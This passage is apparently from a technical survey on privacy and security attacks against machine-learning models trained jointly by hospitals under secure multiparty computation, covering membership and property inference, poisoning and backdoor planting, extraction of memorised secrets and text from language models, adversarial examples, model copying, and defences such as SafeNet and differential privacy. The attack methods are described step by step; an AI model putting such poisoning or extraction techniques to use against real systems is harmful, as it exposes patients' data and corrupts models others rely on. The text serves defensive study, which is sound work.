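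The hospitals could also reveal some layers of a network and hide others. In *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) found that membership inference relies mainly on the later layers, while model inversion, which tries to reconstruct a model's inputs, relies on the first ones. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage by a factor of 17.8, and training ran about four times faster than with every layer encrypted. They trained on small samples to make the models vulnerable, so the factor may not carry over to better-trained models. Hiding the last layer achieves much less once the hospitals answer queries, because the answers come from that layer.

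Some projects can release less than a whole model. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes how institutions can find patterns of immune-cell activity across all their donors. One version of the method needs an intermediate matrix that reveals a good deal about who took part. If the institutions compute that step under MPC or homomorphic encryption and release only the population-wide patterns, one standard membership attack has an AUC of 0.609. AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would give 0.5. A better attack might score higher.

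### Membership inference with shadow models

Every record in the three hospitals' pool comes from a tumour patient, so anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training data also learns that the patient had a tumour. Membership inference, which tests whether a record was in the training data, works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they trained on. The difference is largest in models that overfit, meaning they have learned the quirks of their training records as well as the general pattern.

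Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, introduced the method that most later attacks build on. The attacker doesn't know which records trained the real model, so it trains imitations, called shadow models, on records it has chosen:

1. It collects records that resemble the real training data. It can also make them up from population statistics, or search for inputs that the real model classifies with high confidence.
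2. It trains several shadow models, each on a different part of these records, in the same way as the real model.
3. It queries each shadow model with records from inside and outside that model's training set, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. It trains an attack model to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. It queries the real model with the patient's record and gives the answer, together with the true outcome, to the attack model.

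In tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right about more than 70 per cent of records in a dataset of Texas hospital stays. Against models trained on 10,000 records of shopping habits, its median accuracy was 94 per cent for those built with Google's training service and 74 per cent for those built with Amazon's.

This attack is weak on records that are easy for any model, such as a textbook case, which gets a confident answer whether or not the model trained on it. LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack from *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), therefore uses a separate baseline for each record. The attacker trains some shadow models with the patient's record and some without it, then converts each model's probability p for the correct answer into ln(p/(1 − p)), because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.

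Suppose the shadow models' log-odds average 4 when they are trained with the record and 2 when they are trained without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. The real model gives a probability of 0.989, which is a log-odds of 4.5. Under normal distributions, that value is about 20 times as likely if the record was in the training data than if it was not, which suggests that it was.

### From error rates to a probability

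Whether a factor of 20 is convincing depends on how likely membership was to begin with. If one candidate in ten is a member, the odds start at 1 to 9, and multiplying them by 20 gives 20 to 9, or a probability of 69 per cent.

The same reasoning, known as Bayes' rule, applies to an attack's error rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. If a fraction π of the candidates are members, the probability that a flagged person is a member is

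π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) lists a true-positive rate of 86 per cent and a false-positive rate of 38.64 per cent for the original shadow-model attack on the Texas data. Among 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members (their records were in the training data), the attack would flag 860 members and 3,478 non-members, so a flagged person would have only a 20 per cent chance of being a member. LiRA's rates on the same data are 33.2 and 0.1 per cent. It would flag 332 members and 9 non-members, so a flagged person would have a 97 per cent chance of being a member.

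The second attack finds far fewer members, but nearly all the records it labels as members were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore argues for judging attacks by how many members they find at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Earlier papers often reported results equivalent to false-positive rates between 3 and 40 per cent.

Even a good attack becomes less reliable when members are rare. If 100 of the 10,000 people are members, LiRA flags 33 of them and 10 non-members, and the probability that a flagged person is a member falls to 77 per cent. An attacker with outside knowledge can start from a higher probability, but then a positive result reveals less. Someone who already knows that a patient had this tumour and went to one of the three hospitals learns little from it.

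### Secure inference under attack

The hospitals might hope that the approximations in MPC distort the scores enough to spoil these attacks. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIGuard*, tested this idea. They trained models on five datasets and ran inference with the softmax approximations of four MPC systems, SecureML, CrypTen, Piranha and a protocol by Aly and Smart. Then they gave the resulting scores to five membership attacks, including shadow models and LiRA. The table shows the accuracy of the best attack in each case, with equal numbers of members and non-members:

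| Data | No MPC | SecureML | CrypTen | Piranha | Aly and Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60.5% | 86.6% | 61.6% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 82.5% | 90.9% | 82.6% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 78.0% | 74.7% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 77.0% |
| Location30 (places visited) | 99.3% | 88.7% | 99.1% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
| Texas100 (hospital stays) | 77.4% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 81.3% | 78.4% |

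The softmax approximations used by CrypTen and by Aly and Smart closely match the exact function, so their scores leak about as much as ordinary softmax scores. Cruder approximations have unpredictable effects. Piranha's approximation lowered the best attack's accuracy on four datasets but raised it by 3.87 percentage points on the hospital data, and SecureML's raised it by 26 points on CIFAR-10.

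Piranha's low figures are also less reassuring than they look. On CIFAR-10, LiRA was right only 26.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who noticed this, for example by testing on shadow models with the same approximation, could reverse every answer and be right 73.1 per cent of the time, well above the 59.1 per cent in the table.

A client who colludes with one of the servers can learn which approximation the protocol uses and how long each step takes, and so imitate the system more closely. Wang and colleagues respond by adding noise to the hidden scores before the client sees them.

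These tests changed only the softmax step, so they don't show whether rounding errors during training make a model leak more or less. But developers who rely on noise for protection have to choose the noise for that purpose, and the errors in an approximation depend instead on what was convenient to compute.

### What a fellow trainer learns about another hospital

A fellow trainer may want to know, for example, what share of another hospital's patients are poor, or what share make frequent insurance claims. One answer from the model reveals almost nothing about these proportions, so the property-inference attack by Zhang and colleagues combines many answers. The attacker trains half its shadow models on data with one mix of patients and half on data with another, adding its own records to each training set. It sends the same list of records to every shadow model and joins each model's scores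 into one row. It then trains a simple classifier on these rows to tell the two mixes apart, and applies the classifier to the real model's scores.

In the main test, the attacker had to say whether one third or two thirds of the other party's records had a certain attribute value. Guessing would be right half the time. With US census records and a logistic regression, the attacker was right about income 98 per cent of the time. With medical records and a small neural network, the attacker's accuracy was 75 per cent for the number of claims but only 61 per cent for sex. Across all the datasets, accuracy ranged from 61 to 98 per cent when the training data included the attribute and from 59 to 96 per cent when it did not.

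Simple models were easier to attack. In tests with an artificial attribute added to the census data, the attacks' average accuracy was 84.5 per cent against logistic regression and 71.3 per cent against neural networks. An outsider who had contributed no records did better than a party that had helped train the model, because that party's own records weakened the signal. When the artificial attribute was related to the outcome the model predicted, the outsider was right more than 90 per cent of the time. A party that joins an existing group is more exposed than the earlier members, because an attacker can compare the models from before and after that party joined.

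The honest party also benefits from taking part, with results 0.58 to 5.90 per cent better than those of a model trained only on its own records. A hospital at the lower end of that range might reasonably decide that the improvement doesn't justify revealing its patient mix to a competitor.

### Poisoned records that expose other people's

Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker contributes honest data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) dropped that assumption and found that a participant in the training can choose its own records so that the model reveals more about the other participants' records.

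A simple example is a classifier that labels a new record by a majority vote among the five most similar training records. The attacker wants to know whether a certain patient, whose tumour spread, is in the training data. It contributes four copies of the patient's record, two labelled "spread" and two "not spread", and one slightly altered copy labelled "not spread". It can then find out with certainty by querying the model once with the patient's record. If the patient is absent, the attacker's five records decide the vote, three to two for "not spread". If the patient is present, the genuine record displaces the altered copy, and the vote is three to two for "spread".

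A similar attack works on neural networks, even though they don't count votes. The attacker adds several copies of the target's record, all with the same wrong label. This makes the model favour the wrong label, but noticeably less so if the training data also contains the genuine record. Correctly labelled copies wouldn't work, because they would make the model confident in the correct label whether or not the genuine record was present.

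Tramèr and colleagues tested this poisoning attack on CIFAR-10 with about 25,000 training images. Adding eight mislabelled copies of each target raised the share of targets that LiRA identified from 7 to 59 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When the attacker identified half of the targets, the false-positive rate was 24 per cent without poisoning and 0.05 per cent with it. At those rates, if one candidate in ten is a member, poisoning raises the probability that a flagged candidate is a member from 19 to 99 per cent.

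People with ordinary records lose the most privacy when an attacker adds mislabelled copies of their records to the training data. Among the 5 per cent of images that were hardest to identify, four such copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 to 43 per cent. With 16 copies, the attacker could identify 43 per cent of targets without shadow models, by using the same confidence threshold for all of them.

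The attacker has to know the target's record before training, at least roughly. Using a similar image instead of the exact one reduced the detection rate by a factor of less than 1.6. Attacking 250 people at once lowered the model's accuracy from 92 to 88 per cent, which the other trainers might notice.

In another test, designed with joint training between two hospitals in mind, one party supplied half the data and gave all its records the same label, without targeting anyone in particular. This raised the share of the other party's records that LiRA detected from 9 to 16 per cent, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When LiRA was set to detect half of those records, its false-positive rate fell from 24 to 3 per cent.

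Active security stops a server from cheating to get a similar effect, but it doesn't stop a party from poisoning its own records. MPC even helps the poisoner, because nobody can check the pooled records for odd ones. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the relevance of MPC's guarantees when parties can choose their data freely. That slightly overstates the problem, because without MPC or some substitute the other party could read the records directly. But MPC doesn't make it safe for the hospitals to let in partners they don't trust.

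Poisoning can also make membership tests give false results. In *What Really is a Member?* (2025), Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues altered the training data of language models so that these tests did much worse than random guessing. A hospital that suspects a company of training on its patients' notes therefore can't rely on such a test as proof if the company chose the rest of the data.

### Inversion and memorised text

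According to Shokri and colleagues, model inversion either infers a hidden feature of some input from the model's output or finds features typical of a whole class. They point out that it doesn't produce an actual training record. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore describe it too broadly when they call it an attack that uses a finished model's scores to reconstruct its training data.

The harm from inversion depends on what each class represents, because inversion produces a typical member of a class. In a face-recognition model, each class is one person, so the result can look like that person. The three hospitals' model has two classes, tumours that spread and tumours that did not, so inversion would produce something like an average patient.

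Inferring a person's hidden feature is more personal, but it also works on people outside the training data. If the model links a certain blood value to spreading tumours, the link holds equally for patients of a fourth hospital that took no part in training. Shokri and colleagues argue that no useful model can avoid this, because finding such links is the purpose of training.

Language models can reproduce their training data word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly exact passages from commercial models and, in a few cases, entire books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found were heavily memorised by another model, so their results are a poor guide to how often a model would repeat a clinical note that appeared once in its training data.

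Poisoning makes rare secrets easier to extract. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in the training text of a language model. Without poisoning, an attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it. After the attacker added 64 sentences to the training data, 230 guesses were enough.

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knew the layout of a form but had never seen the secret in it, such as a social security number. By contributing training data alone, the attacker made language models reveal up to 86 per cent of the secrets, and models that handle both images and text up to 83 per cent. In federated learning, one malicious participant recovered up to 100 per cent of honest participants' secrets from language models and up to 86 per cent from image-and-text models. Differentially private training stopped the models from generating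 the secrets, but Al Mamun and colleagues could still recover them by comparing the model's loss on different candidates. That attack needs a service that returns losses or probabilities as well as text.

### Where the attacks are weak

Large models that see each text only once are hard to attack. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 shadow models to run LiRA against language models with 10 million to 1 billion weights (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025). After one pass through the data, the attack's AUC was below 0.7 for every model size and only 0.55 for the largest. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA flagged most strongly in one model, 713 were members, but half of all candidates were members.

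More passes over the training data made the attack stronger. For one model, the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. For another, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to extract the texts that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest text to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. They found no correlation between the two kinds of leak, so a project that passes a test for membership inference still has to test for extraction.

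Smaller models can also be hard to attack. Jebreel and Sánchez ran LiRA against models trained on image and shopping data with standard precautions against overfitting. They had the attacker set its threshold using only its own shadow models, and assumed that at most one candidate in ten was a member. Under these conditions, the probability that a flagged record was a member often fell well below the near-certainty reported earlier. Repeating the training with a different random seed also changed which records the attack flagged, although the ranking of records by risk was more stable. Starting from a model pretrained on other data weakened the attack further and improved the model's accuracy.

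Jebreel and colleagues reviewed 13 well-known membership inference attacks in 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and checked each against four conditions. The target model had to be free of serious overfitting and about as accurate as the best available. The attack had to need only a reasonable amount of computation, and at least 95 per cent of the records it flagged had to be members when one candidate in ten was a member. No attack met all four conditions at once. They also argue that membership rarely proves anything about a person. If the training data covers a whole population, membership is already known, and if it doesn't, a person can plausibly deny being in it. They conclude that defences which reduce accuracy are usually unjustified.

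This is good evidence that many published success rates overstate the danger. But the argument about denial sets too high a standard for medical data, because an insurer that is 90 per cent sure of a diagnosis can act on it without proof. None of the 13 attacks uses poisoning, which another party in the joint training could add.

Jebreel and colleagues treat an attack as disproportionate if it takes as much computation as training the target. This test also suits MPC badly, because training under MPC can take about 2,000 times as long as ordinary training. An attacker who trains without MPC could make LiRA's 256 shadow models with much less computation than the hospitals used for one protected model.

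The results for single-pass training also do not apply to the kind of language-model training that is currently feasible under MPC. Xie's fine-tuning run on film reviews went through its 32 training texts 150 times. The attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 14.0 per cent of the training texts of fine-tuned models at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for earlier methods. If one candidate in ten is a training text, a flagged text has a 94 per cent probability of being one. The attack needs no shadow models and only two model runs per text.

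The three hospitals' logistic regression is probably among the safer cases, because with 101 weights and about 9,000 training records it can memorise little about individual patients. The patients most at risk are those with very unusual values and those whose records another of the hospitals already has and chooses to poison.

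## Attacks on the model's behaviour: crafted inputs, poisoned data and stolen weights

An attacker can harm the three hospitals' project without learning anything about a patient. A client can craft a query that gets a wrong answer, a participant can supply records that teach the model a false rule, and a competitor can copy the finished model. MPC computes the function the parties agreed on, so any of these weaknesses in that function remain when it is computed on secret shares.

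### Small changes that flip an answer

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model answer wrongly. Suppose a logistic regression has 100 features, each with a weight of 0.2 or −0.2, and a patient's weighted sum is −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38. The attacker raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers the others by 0.05. Each change adds only 0.01 to the sum, but together they add 1, and the probability rises to 0.62. Shifts this small would rarely stand out in features that run from 0 to 1.

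A doctor has no reason to send such a query, but an applicant might if an insurer used the model to set premiums. Without access to the weights, the applicant can start from a genuine record, submit many slightly different versions and keep the changes that move the score in their favour. With secure inference, the operator could count the queries but would not see that thousands of them were nearly identical.

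Limiting each client's queries still helps. *MPCDIFF* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2024) needed 275,700 queries to find 100 adversarial examples for a small digit-recognition network running under CrypTen, or about 2,750 for each. A limit of a few hundred would make this kind of search much harder. *RobPI* (2026) proposes adding noise near the network's output, so that the attacker can't tell whether a change to the input helped. Noise added earlier has little effect, because the later layers of networks designed for private inference largely cancel it. An attacker could probably average out much of the noise by repeating each query, but would reach the query limit sooner.

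### When the version on shares answers differently

MPC can also introduce new weaknesses, because rounding and approximations make a model computed on shares behave slightly differently from the ordinary version. Pang and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples against the MPC version of a network, and the ordinary version classified 57 of them correctly. A normal accuracy test would hardly have revealed this weakness, since the MPC version scored 97.25 per cent and the ordinary one 98.65.

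Pang and colleagues therefore built a tool that searches for such inputs. It makes a small random change to a test record, runs the result through both versions, and keeps the change if it widens the gap between their outputs. It repeats this until the predictions differ. They tested three networks, one that recognised digits, one that predicted missed credit-card payments and one that predicted which customers would open a deposit account. They ran each network under three software packages, CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and PySyft.

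After 135,000 changes, the tool had found 1,055 inputs that the ordinary models classified correctly and the MPC versions got wrong. Most were digits, and the digit network contains far more approximated operations than the other two networks. The ordinary and MPC versions also disagreed on 111 of the 12,000 unaltered test records.

To repair a model, the developer raises the number of fractional bits, from 12 to around 16 in these tests, and runs more iterations of the approximation for the neurons whose outputs differ most between the versions. The repaired models gave the right answer for about half of the 1,055 inputs, with 0.02 per cent more overhead. Pang and colleagues calculated that overhead from the number of extra iterations instead of timing it. The results varied widely. A first round of repairs, to 40 neurons per network, fixed 97 per cent of the failures for the deposit model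 under PySyft but only 15 per cent for the digit model under TF-Encrypted.

A more thorough repair of the digit network under CrypTen covered 250 neurons and used 16 fractional bits. Repeating the original attack with the same number of queries then produced 19 adversarial examples instead of 100. Only three of these were specific to the MPC version. The other 16 also fooled the ordinary network, and more precise arithmetic does not prevent those. Precision also cannot be increased indefinitely, because above 18 fractional bits values overflowed and accuracy collapsed under CrypTen and PySyft.

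The tool has to run both versions of the model. If the hospitals keep their weights in shares, no ordinary version exists, so they would have to test a similar model trained on public data. That test would show whether their settings are too coarse, but not which real patients would get a wrong answer.

### Training against crafted inputs, and proving that they fail

The usual way to make a network less sensitive is to attack it during training. For each record, the program searches for the small change that raises the error most, then trains on the changed record. A ten-step search runs the network forwards and backwards about eleven times per update instead of once. On secret shares, each run needs the full protocol, so the three-server training run that took 3.5 hours for handwritten digits would take about 38 hours.

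Logistic regression doesn't need the search, because a formula gives its worst case. If each feature can change by at most 0.05, the weighted sum can move by at most 0.05 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the earlier example that is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A patient whose sum is 1.3 therefore stays above 0 whatever the attacker does, while a patient at 0.5 might not. The servers can calculate this limit on shares, using one comparison per weight to find its sign.

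Networks with ReLU need more work. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* presents SecureCROWN, in which a model owner and a data owner compute a similar guarantee on shares, with a dealer's help. The two parties work out the range that each neuron's weighted sum z can take when the input changes by up to the permitted amount. If the range is −1 to 3, it includes 0, where ReLU bends, so they enclose ReLU between two straight lines, 0.75z below and 0.75z + 0.75 above. Replacing every ReLU with lines turns the network into a linear formula, whose worst case they can calculate directly. If the correct class still beats a rival class in that worst case, no permitted change can make the rival win.

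The slope of the lines depends on the range. It is 1 if z is always positive, 0 if z is always negative, and something in between if z can be either. The parties can't choose among these cases without knowing the hidden range, so they use one formula for all of them:

slope = ReLU(upper) / (ReLU(upper) + ReLU(−lower))

For the range −1 to 3 this gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, for 1 to 3 it gives 3/3 = 1, and for −3 to −1 it gives 0/3 = 0. The computation follows the same steps for every neuron, so those steps reveal nothing about the ranges.

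In tests on eight networks that classified digits or small photographs, SecureCROWN reached the same verdict as an ordinary verifier every time. A run took 0.1 to 200 seconds and up to 604 megabytes of traffic. The largest network also needed 31 gigabytes of the dealer's material per run. Each run compares the correct class with only one rival, so checking one photograph against all nine rivals would take about 280 gigabytes. For that network, the method proved 28 of 52 results safe against changes of up to 0.001 per pixel value. The other 24 may also be safe, because the straight lines overestimate what an attacker can do.

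SecureCROWN handles only fully connected ReLU networks and assumes that all parties follow the protocol. It adds a small constant to the denominator of the slope formula to avoid dividing by zero. This shifts the bounds slightly, so a result that passes by a very small margin is not strictly proved. The proof applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not rule out the rounding failures that Pang and colleagues found.

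The guarantee itself can leak information about the model. The data owner receives the worst-case margin as a number that depends on the hidden weights. With a logistic regression, the data owner could work out the total size of the weights from two runs with different permitted changes. Revealing only whether the margin is positive would leak less.

### Records that are well formed and harmful

Poisoned training records can change a model's decisions as well as make it leak more information. A participant who supplies them can do more lasting damage than a client who sends a crafted query, because the records can affect every later answer.

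In *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019) give the example of banks that pool their data to predict whether a mortgage applicant should be rejected. One bank alters its records to link rejection to gender or race. The other banks then turn away good customers, who may go to the dishonest bank instead.

They tested this with ten parties, each holding a tenth of the data. A party received the joint model only if it did better on that party's validation records than a model trained on the party's data alone. The attacker altered 5 per cent of all training records, which is half of one party's share:

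| Task | False link | Records with the attribute that got the attacker's label, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting education from census data | Black people have little education | 0% | 22% |
| Predicting missed credit-card payments | Single men miss payments | 11% | 23% |
| Sorting newsgroup posts by topic | Posts containing "Computer" are about baseball | 0% | 37% |

The joint model still beat the parties' own models, so every party would have accepted it. Hayes and Ohrimenko found that checking accuracy, comparing the parties' data distributions and cross-validating on each party's data helped but did not reliably expose or remove the false link.

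Their defence trains a second model alongside the first to predict, from the first model's output, which party a record came from. The first model is trained to make this prediction fail, so it learns to ignore patterns that appear in only one party's records. This could also remove real knowledge. If one of the three hospitals treats most of the patients with a rare form of the tumour, the first model could learn to ignore what that hospital's records show about it.

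A backdoor is harder to notice than a false link because it affects only inputs that contain the attacker's trigger. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained a model to tell the digits 1 and 7 apart, using data from 20 owners. One owner added 100 pictures of a 1 with a white pixel in the top-left corner, labelled as 7. When tested on 100 pictures of a 1 with that pixel, the model classified all of them as 7. It still classified about 99 per cent of normal pictures correctly. The results were similar under four MPC protocols, two of them actively secure.

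In another attack on the same task, a single owner made the model misclassify 98 per cent of a chosen set of pictures without using a trigger. The attack lowered overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which the other owners would probably notice.

### Letting local models vote

SafeNet limits each owner's influence instead of trying to recognise bad records. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that many defences against backdoors work only for certain kinds of data or model, and cite work by Goldwasser and others on backdoors that no defence can detect. SafeNet works as follows:

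1. Each owner sets aside a tenth of its records for testing and trains a model on the rest, on its own machine and without cryptography.
2. It sends the model and the test records to the servers as shares.
3. The servers measure each model's accuracy on everybody's test records. For each model they compute a hidden bit, which is 1 if the accuracy is above an agreed threshold and 0 otherwise.
4. When a query arrives, every model predicts a class. The servers multiply each vote by the model's hidden bit, add up the votes and return only the winning class.

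A dishonest owner can submit any model it likes but still gets only one vote. If 17 of 20 models vote for one class and three for another, an attacker would have to change seven votes to produce a tie, so up to six poisoned models could not have changed that answer.

The table compares SafeNet with ordinary joint training, using ten owners and four servers with active security. The task was to classify small pictures of clothing, and the joint model was trained for ten passes through the data. In the targeted attack, one owner tried to get 100 pictures misclassified, choosing ones that models already classified with low confidence.

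| | One joint model | SafeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training time under MPC | 3.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Training traffic | 2.8 TB | 76 GB |
| Time per query | 3.5 milliseconds | 26 milliseconds |
| Accuracy with one owner planting a backdoor | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| Success of the backdoor | 100% | 0% |
| Success of the targeted attack | 100% | 32% |

SafeNet's training time excludes the owners' local work, which is fast because it needs no cryptography. Owners who can't train a model themselves can have the servers do it. In a three-server test where two of the ten owners did this, SafeNet was only 1.8 times as fast as joint training.

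Queries take longer because the servers must run every model. If all the owners start from the same public model and retrain only its last layer, the servers can run the other layers just once per query. With the clothing pictures, a query then took 1.6 times as long as with a single model.

SafeNet works well only if each owner can train a fairly accurate model alone. In a test on small colour photographs, ten owners retrained the last layer of a public model. The vote of their models was 62.8 per cent accurate, compared with 65 per cent for training on the combined data. Chaudhari and colleagues could guarantee only 51.9 per cent accuracy with one poisoned owner and 39.8 per cent with two.

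Differences between the owners' data also weaken the vote. In the most extreme test, most owners had pictures of only a few kinds of clothing. Their models averaged 17 per cent accuracy on the common test records, and the protection against poisoning broke down. Chaudhari and colleagues recommend not using SafeNet in such cases. Owners can detect the problem with the accuracy check, which takes only minutes.

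The formal guarantee also assumes that most owners are honest and that their models' errors are independent. If honest models are wrong at most 20 per cent of the time, the guarantee covers up to seven poisoned owners out of 20. Protection is probably weaker in practice, because models trained on similar patients tend to fail on the same difficult cases.

Three hospitals are too few for a vote among separately trained models to work well. Suppose two honest models are each right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and a poisoned third model always votes for the wrong answer. The vote is right only when both honest models are right, which is 81 per cent of the time, so each honest hospital would do better with its own model. Separately trained models also can't learn patterns that appear only when the records are pooled, and learning those patterns was the hospitals' reason for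 training together. Choosing partners carefully and testing the joint model on records that each hospital knows well are more realistic safeguards, although neither would reliably find a backdoor.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor might pose as a client to copy the model and use it without permission. Copying a simple model takes very few queries. The hospitals' logistic regression has 100 weights and a bias. A client who receives a probability p can compute ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the weighted sum. If every feature in the query is 0, the sum is the bias. If one feature is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is the bias plus that feature's weight. The client therefore has the whole model after 101 queries.

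Blocking these odd-looking queries would not help much, since 101 sufficiently different patient records give 101 equations that the client can solve for the same weights. Rounding the probability, or returning only "likely" or "unlikely", forces the client to send more queries and makes the copy less exact. Secure inference does not prevent this copying, because the client gets the same answers as an ordinary query would return.

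Deep networks are harder to copy. Functions such as ReLU discard information between layers, so a client who sees just the final scores usually needs many queries and gets only an approximate copy.

### Clients that break the protocol

Passively secure inference can remove much of that difficulty. In many two-party systems, the client and server compute the network layer by layer, and the client holds one share of every value inside it. A client that departs from the protocol can alter its shares between layers without the server detecting it. The client then gets answers that no ordinary query could produce, and these reveal much more about the weights.

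*Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) showed that such a client can learn the weights exactly, with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best method that uses ordinary queries. The attack also works on much deeper networks. Lehmkuhl and colleagues argue that clients are more likely to cheat than servers, because a service has one server but many clients, who have different motives and can easily stay anonymous.

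Muse, their defence, protects against a client that cheats in any way but assumes that the server follows the protocol. It attaches authentication tags to the client's shares so that the server can detect altered shares. The ReLU steps use garbled circuits, which the client can evaluate only with the right keys. Another protocol gives the client these keys only if its input matches the shares it received earlier.

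Muse takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long to answer a query as Delphi, a similar passive protocol, and uses 1.4 times the traffic. Most of the extra work comes before the query, when traffic was about 20 times higher in one test. Muse was still 13 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that protect against dishonest clients.

Chandran, Gupta and colleagues (2022) later reduced this overhead with *SIMC*, which uses a new method for ReLU to send 23 to 29 times less traffic than Muse and run up to 11.4 times faster. They report that it also outperformed the best passive system of the time. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) nevertheless describes SIMC as far from practical and presents a more efficient version.

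Newer protocols also protect against a dishonest server. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that Mosformer runs the language models BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading passively secure systems, or faster, once the preparation is complete. Zeng, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe Shark (2025) as the leading actively secure system for two parties. Their paper, *LightShark*, adds active security to a comparison method whose keys are half the usual length, which should reduce the preparation.

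Active security does not restrict what a client submits as input. In the system in *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the client runs the first part of a language model itself and submits the result, a list of numbers, for the rest of the computation. A dishonest client could submit numbers that no real text would produce and use the answers to learn about the weights. The proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the server that the numbers come from real text without revealing the text.

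The three hospitals can avoid the attack on Muse's predecessors by having their servers do all the computing. A client then only sends shares of its query and receives the answer. It would need a dishonest server's help to alter the computation, and active security would expose the change. A client can still copy the model through ordinary queries, and a model with 101 numbers is so easy to copy that the hospitals can't prevent it. When they decide how much the model may reveal about patients, they should therefore assume that an attacker will have the weights.

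## Protecting the output and testing the protection

The simplest way to make a model reveal less is to release less of it. If the hospitals keep the weights secret-shared, nobody can run unlimited attacks on a copy, and the hospitals control every answer. On its own, this does little to protect a small model, because a client can copy the hospitals' logistic regression with 101 queries.

### Labels and query limits

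The hospitals can return a label, "likely" or "unlikely", instead of a probability. An attacker then can't calculate the model's loss on a record, which is the best single clue to whether the record was in the training data. Copying the model also takes longer, because each label carries one bit, and learning 101 numbers to ten bits each therefore takes at least 1,010 queries. The servers also do less computation, because they need only the sign of the weighted sum and can skip the sigmoid.

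Some membership attacks work with labels alone. The attacker changes a patient's record little by little until the label flips, and the change needed tends to be larger if the model trained on that record. Labels are also less useful to doctors than scores. Wang and colleagues, who built the SIGuard defence for secure inference, argue that users need scores to decide whether to accept a prediction or ask a person to review it. Since the hospitals' model is meant to estimate a probability, rounding it to the nearest 10 per cent may be a better compromise.

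The servers can also limit how many queries each client makes. A limit of 100 queries would block most label-only attacks, which need many queries per record, and would hamper property inference and searches for adversarial examples. It would not protect an individual patient from a client who receives scores, because the simplest membership attack needs only one query. Clients can pool their allowances, so the hospitals have to check each client's identity.

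### What epsilon and delta promise

None of these limits tells the hospitals how much risk remains. Differential privacy (DP) does. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in one patient's record, and a training procedure M that uses random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

One patient's record can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ.

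If δ is negligible, seeing the model can multiply the odds that a patient is a member by at most e^ε. If one candidate in ten is a member, the probability that a candidate flagged by the best possible attack is a member is at most 23 per cent with ε = 1, 69 per cent with ε = 3 and 98 per cent with ε = 6. Real attacks usually achieve much less, but a guarantee with ε = 6 does not rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain that a patient is a member.

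The allowance δ should be well below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because a procedure that published one randomly chosen patient's full record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n. *Private, Efficient, and Accurate* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets δ to a tenth of 1/n, which would be 1/90,000 for 9,000 patients.

The bound holds whatever the other records contain, so another hospital can't break it by poisoning its own data. It also covers anything people later compute from the model, including its answers. But it protects one record at a time. For a patient with records at two hospitals, the guarantee weakens to 2ε, and an attacker can still infer the overall make-up of a hospital's patients. Budgets also add up across training runs, so five models trained on the same records with ε = 1 each have a combined ε of 5. Trial runs count too if anyone sees their results.

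### Noise on the finished weights

For logistic regression, the servers can train as usual and add noise once, to the final weights. *Training Differentially Private Models with Secure Multiparty Computation* describes how to do this on shares:

1. The hospitals or servers scale each record so that its length is at most 1.
2. The servers train with a penalty, Λ, on large weights. Together with the scaling, this ensures that replacing one record moves the list of weights by at most 2/(nΛ).
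3. Each server contributes random bits, and the servers combine them on shares into random numbers that none of them knows. From these they compute a list of noise values with a random direction and a random length, one value per weight.
4. They add the noise to the weights and open only the result.

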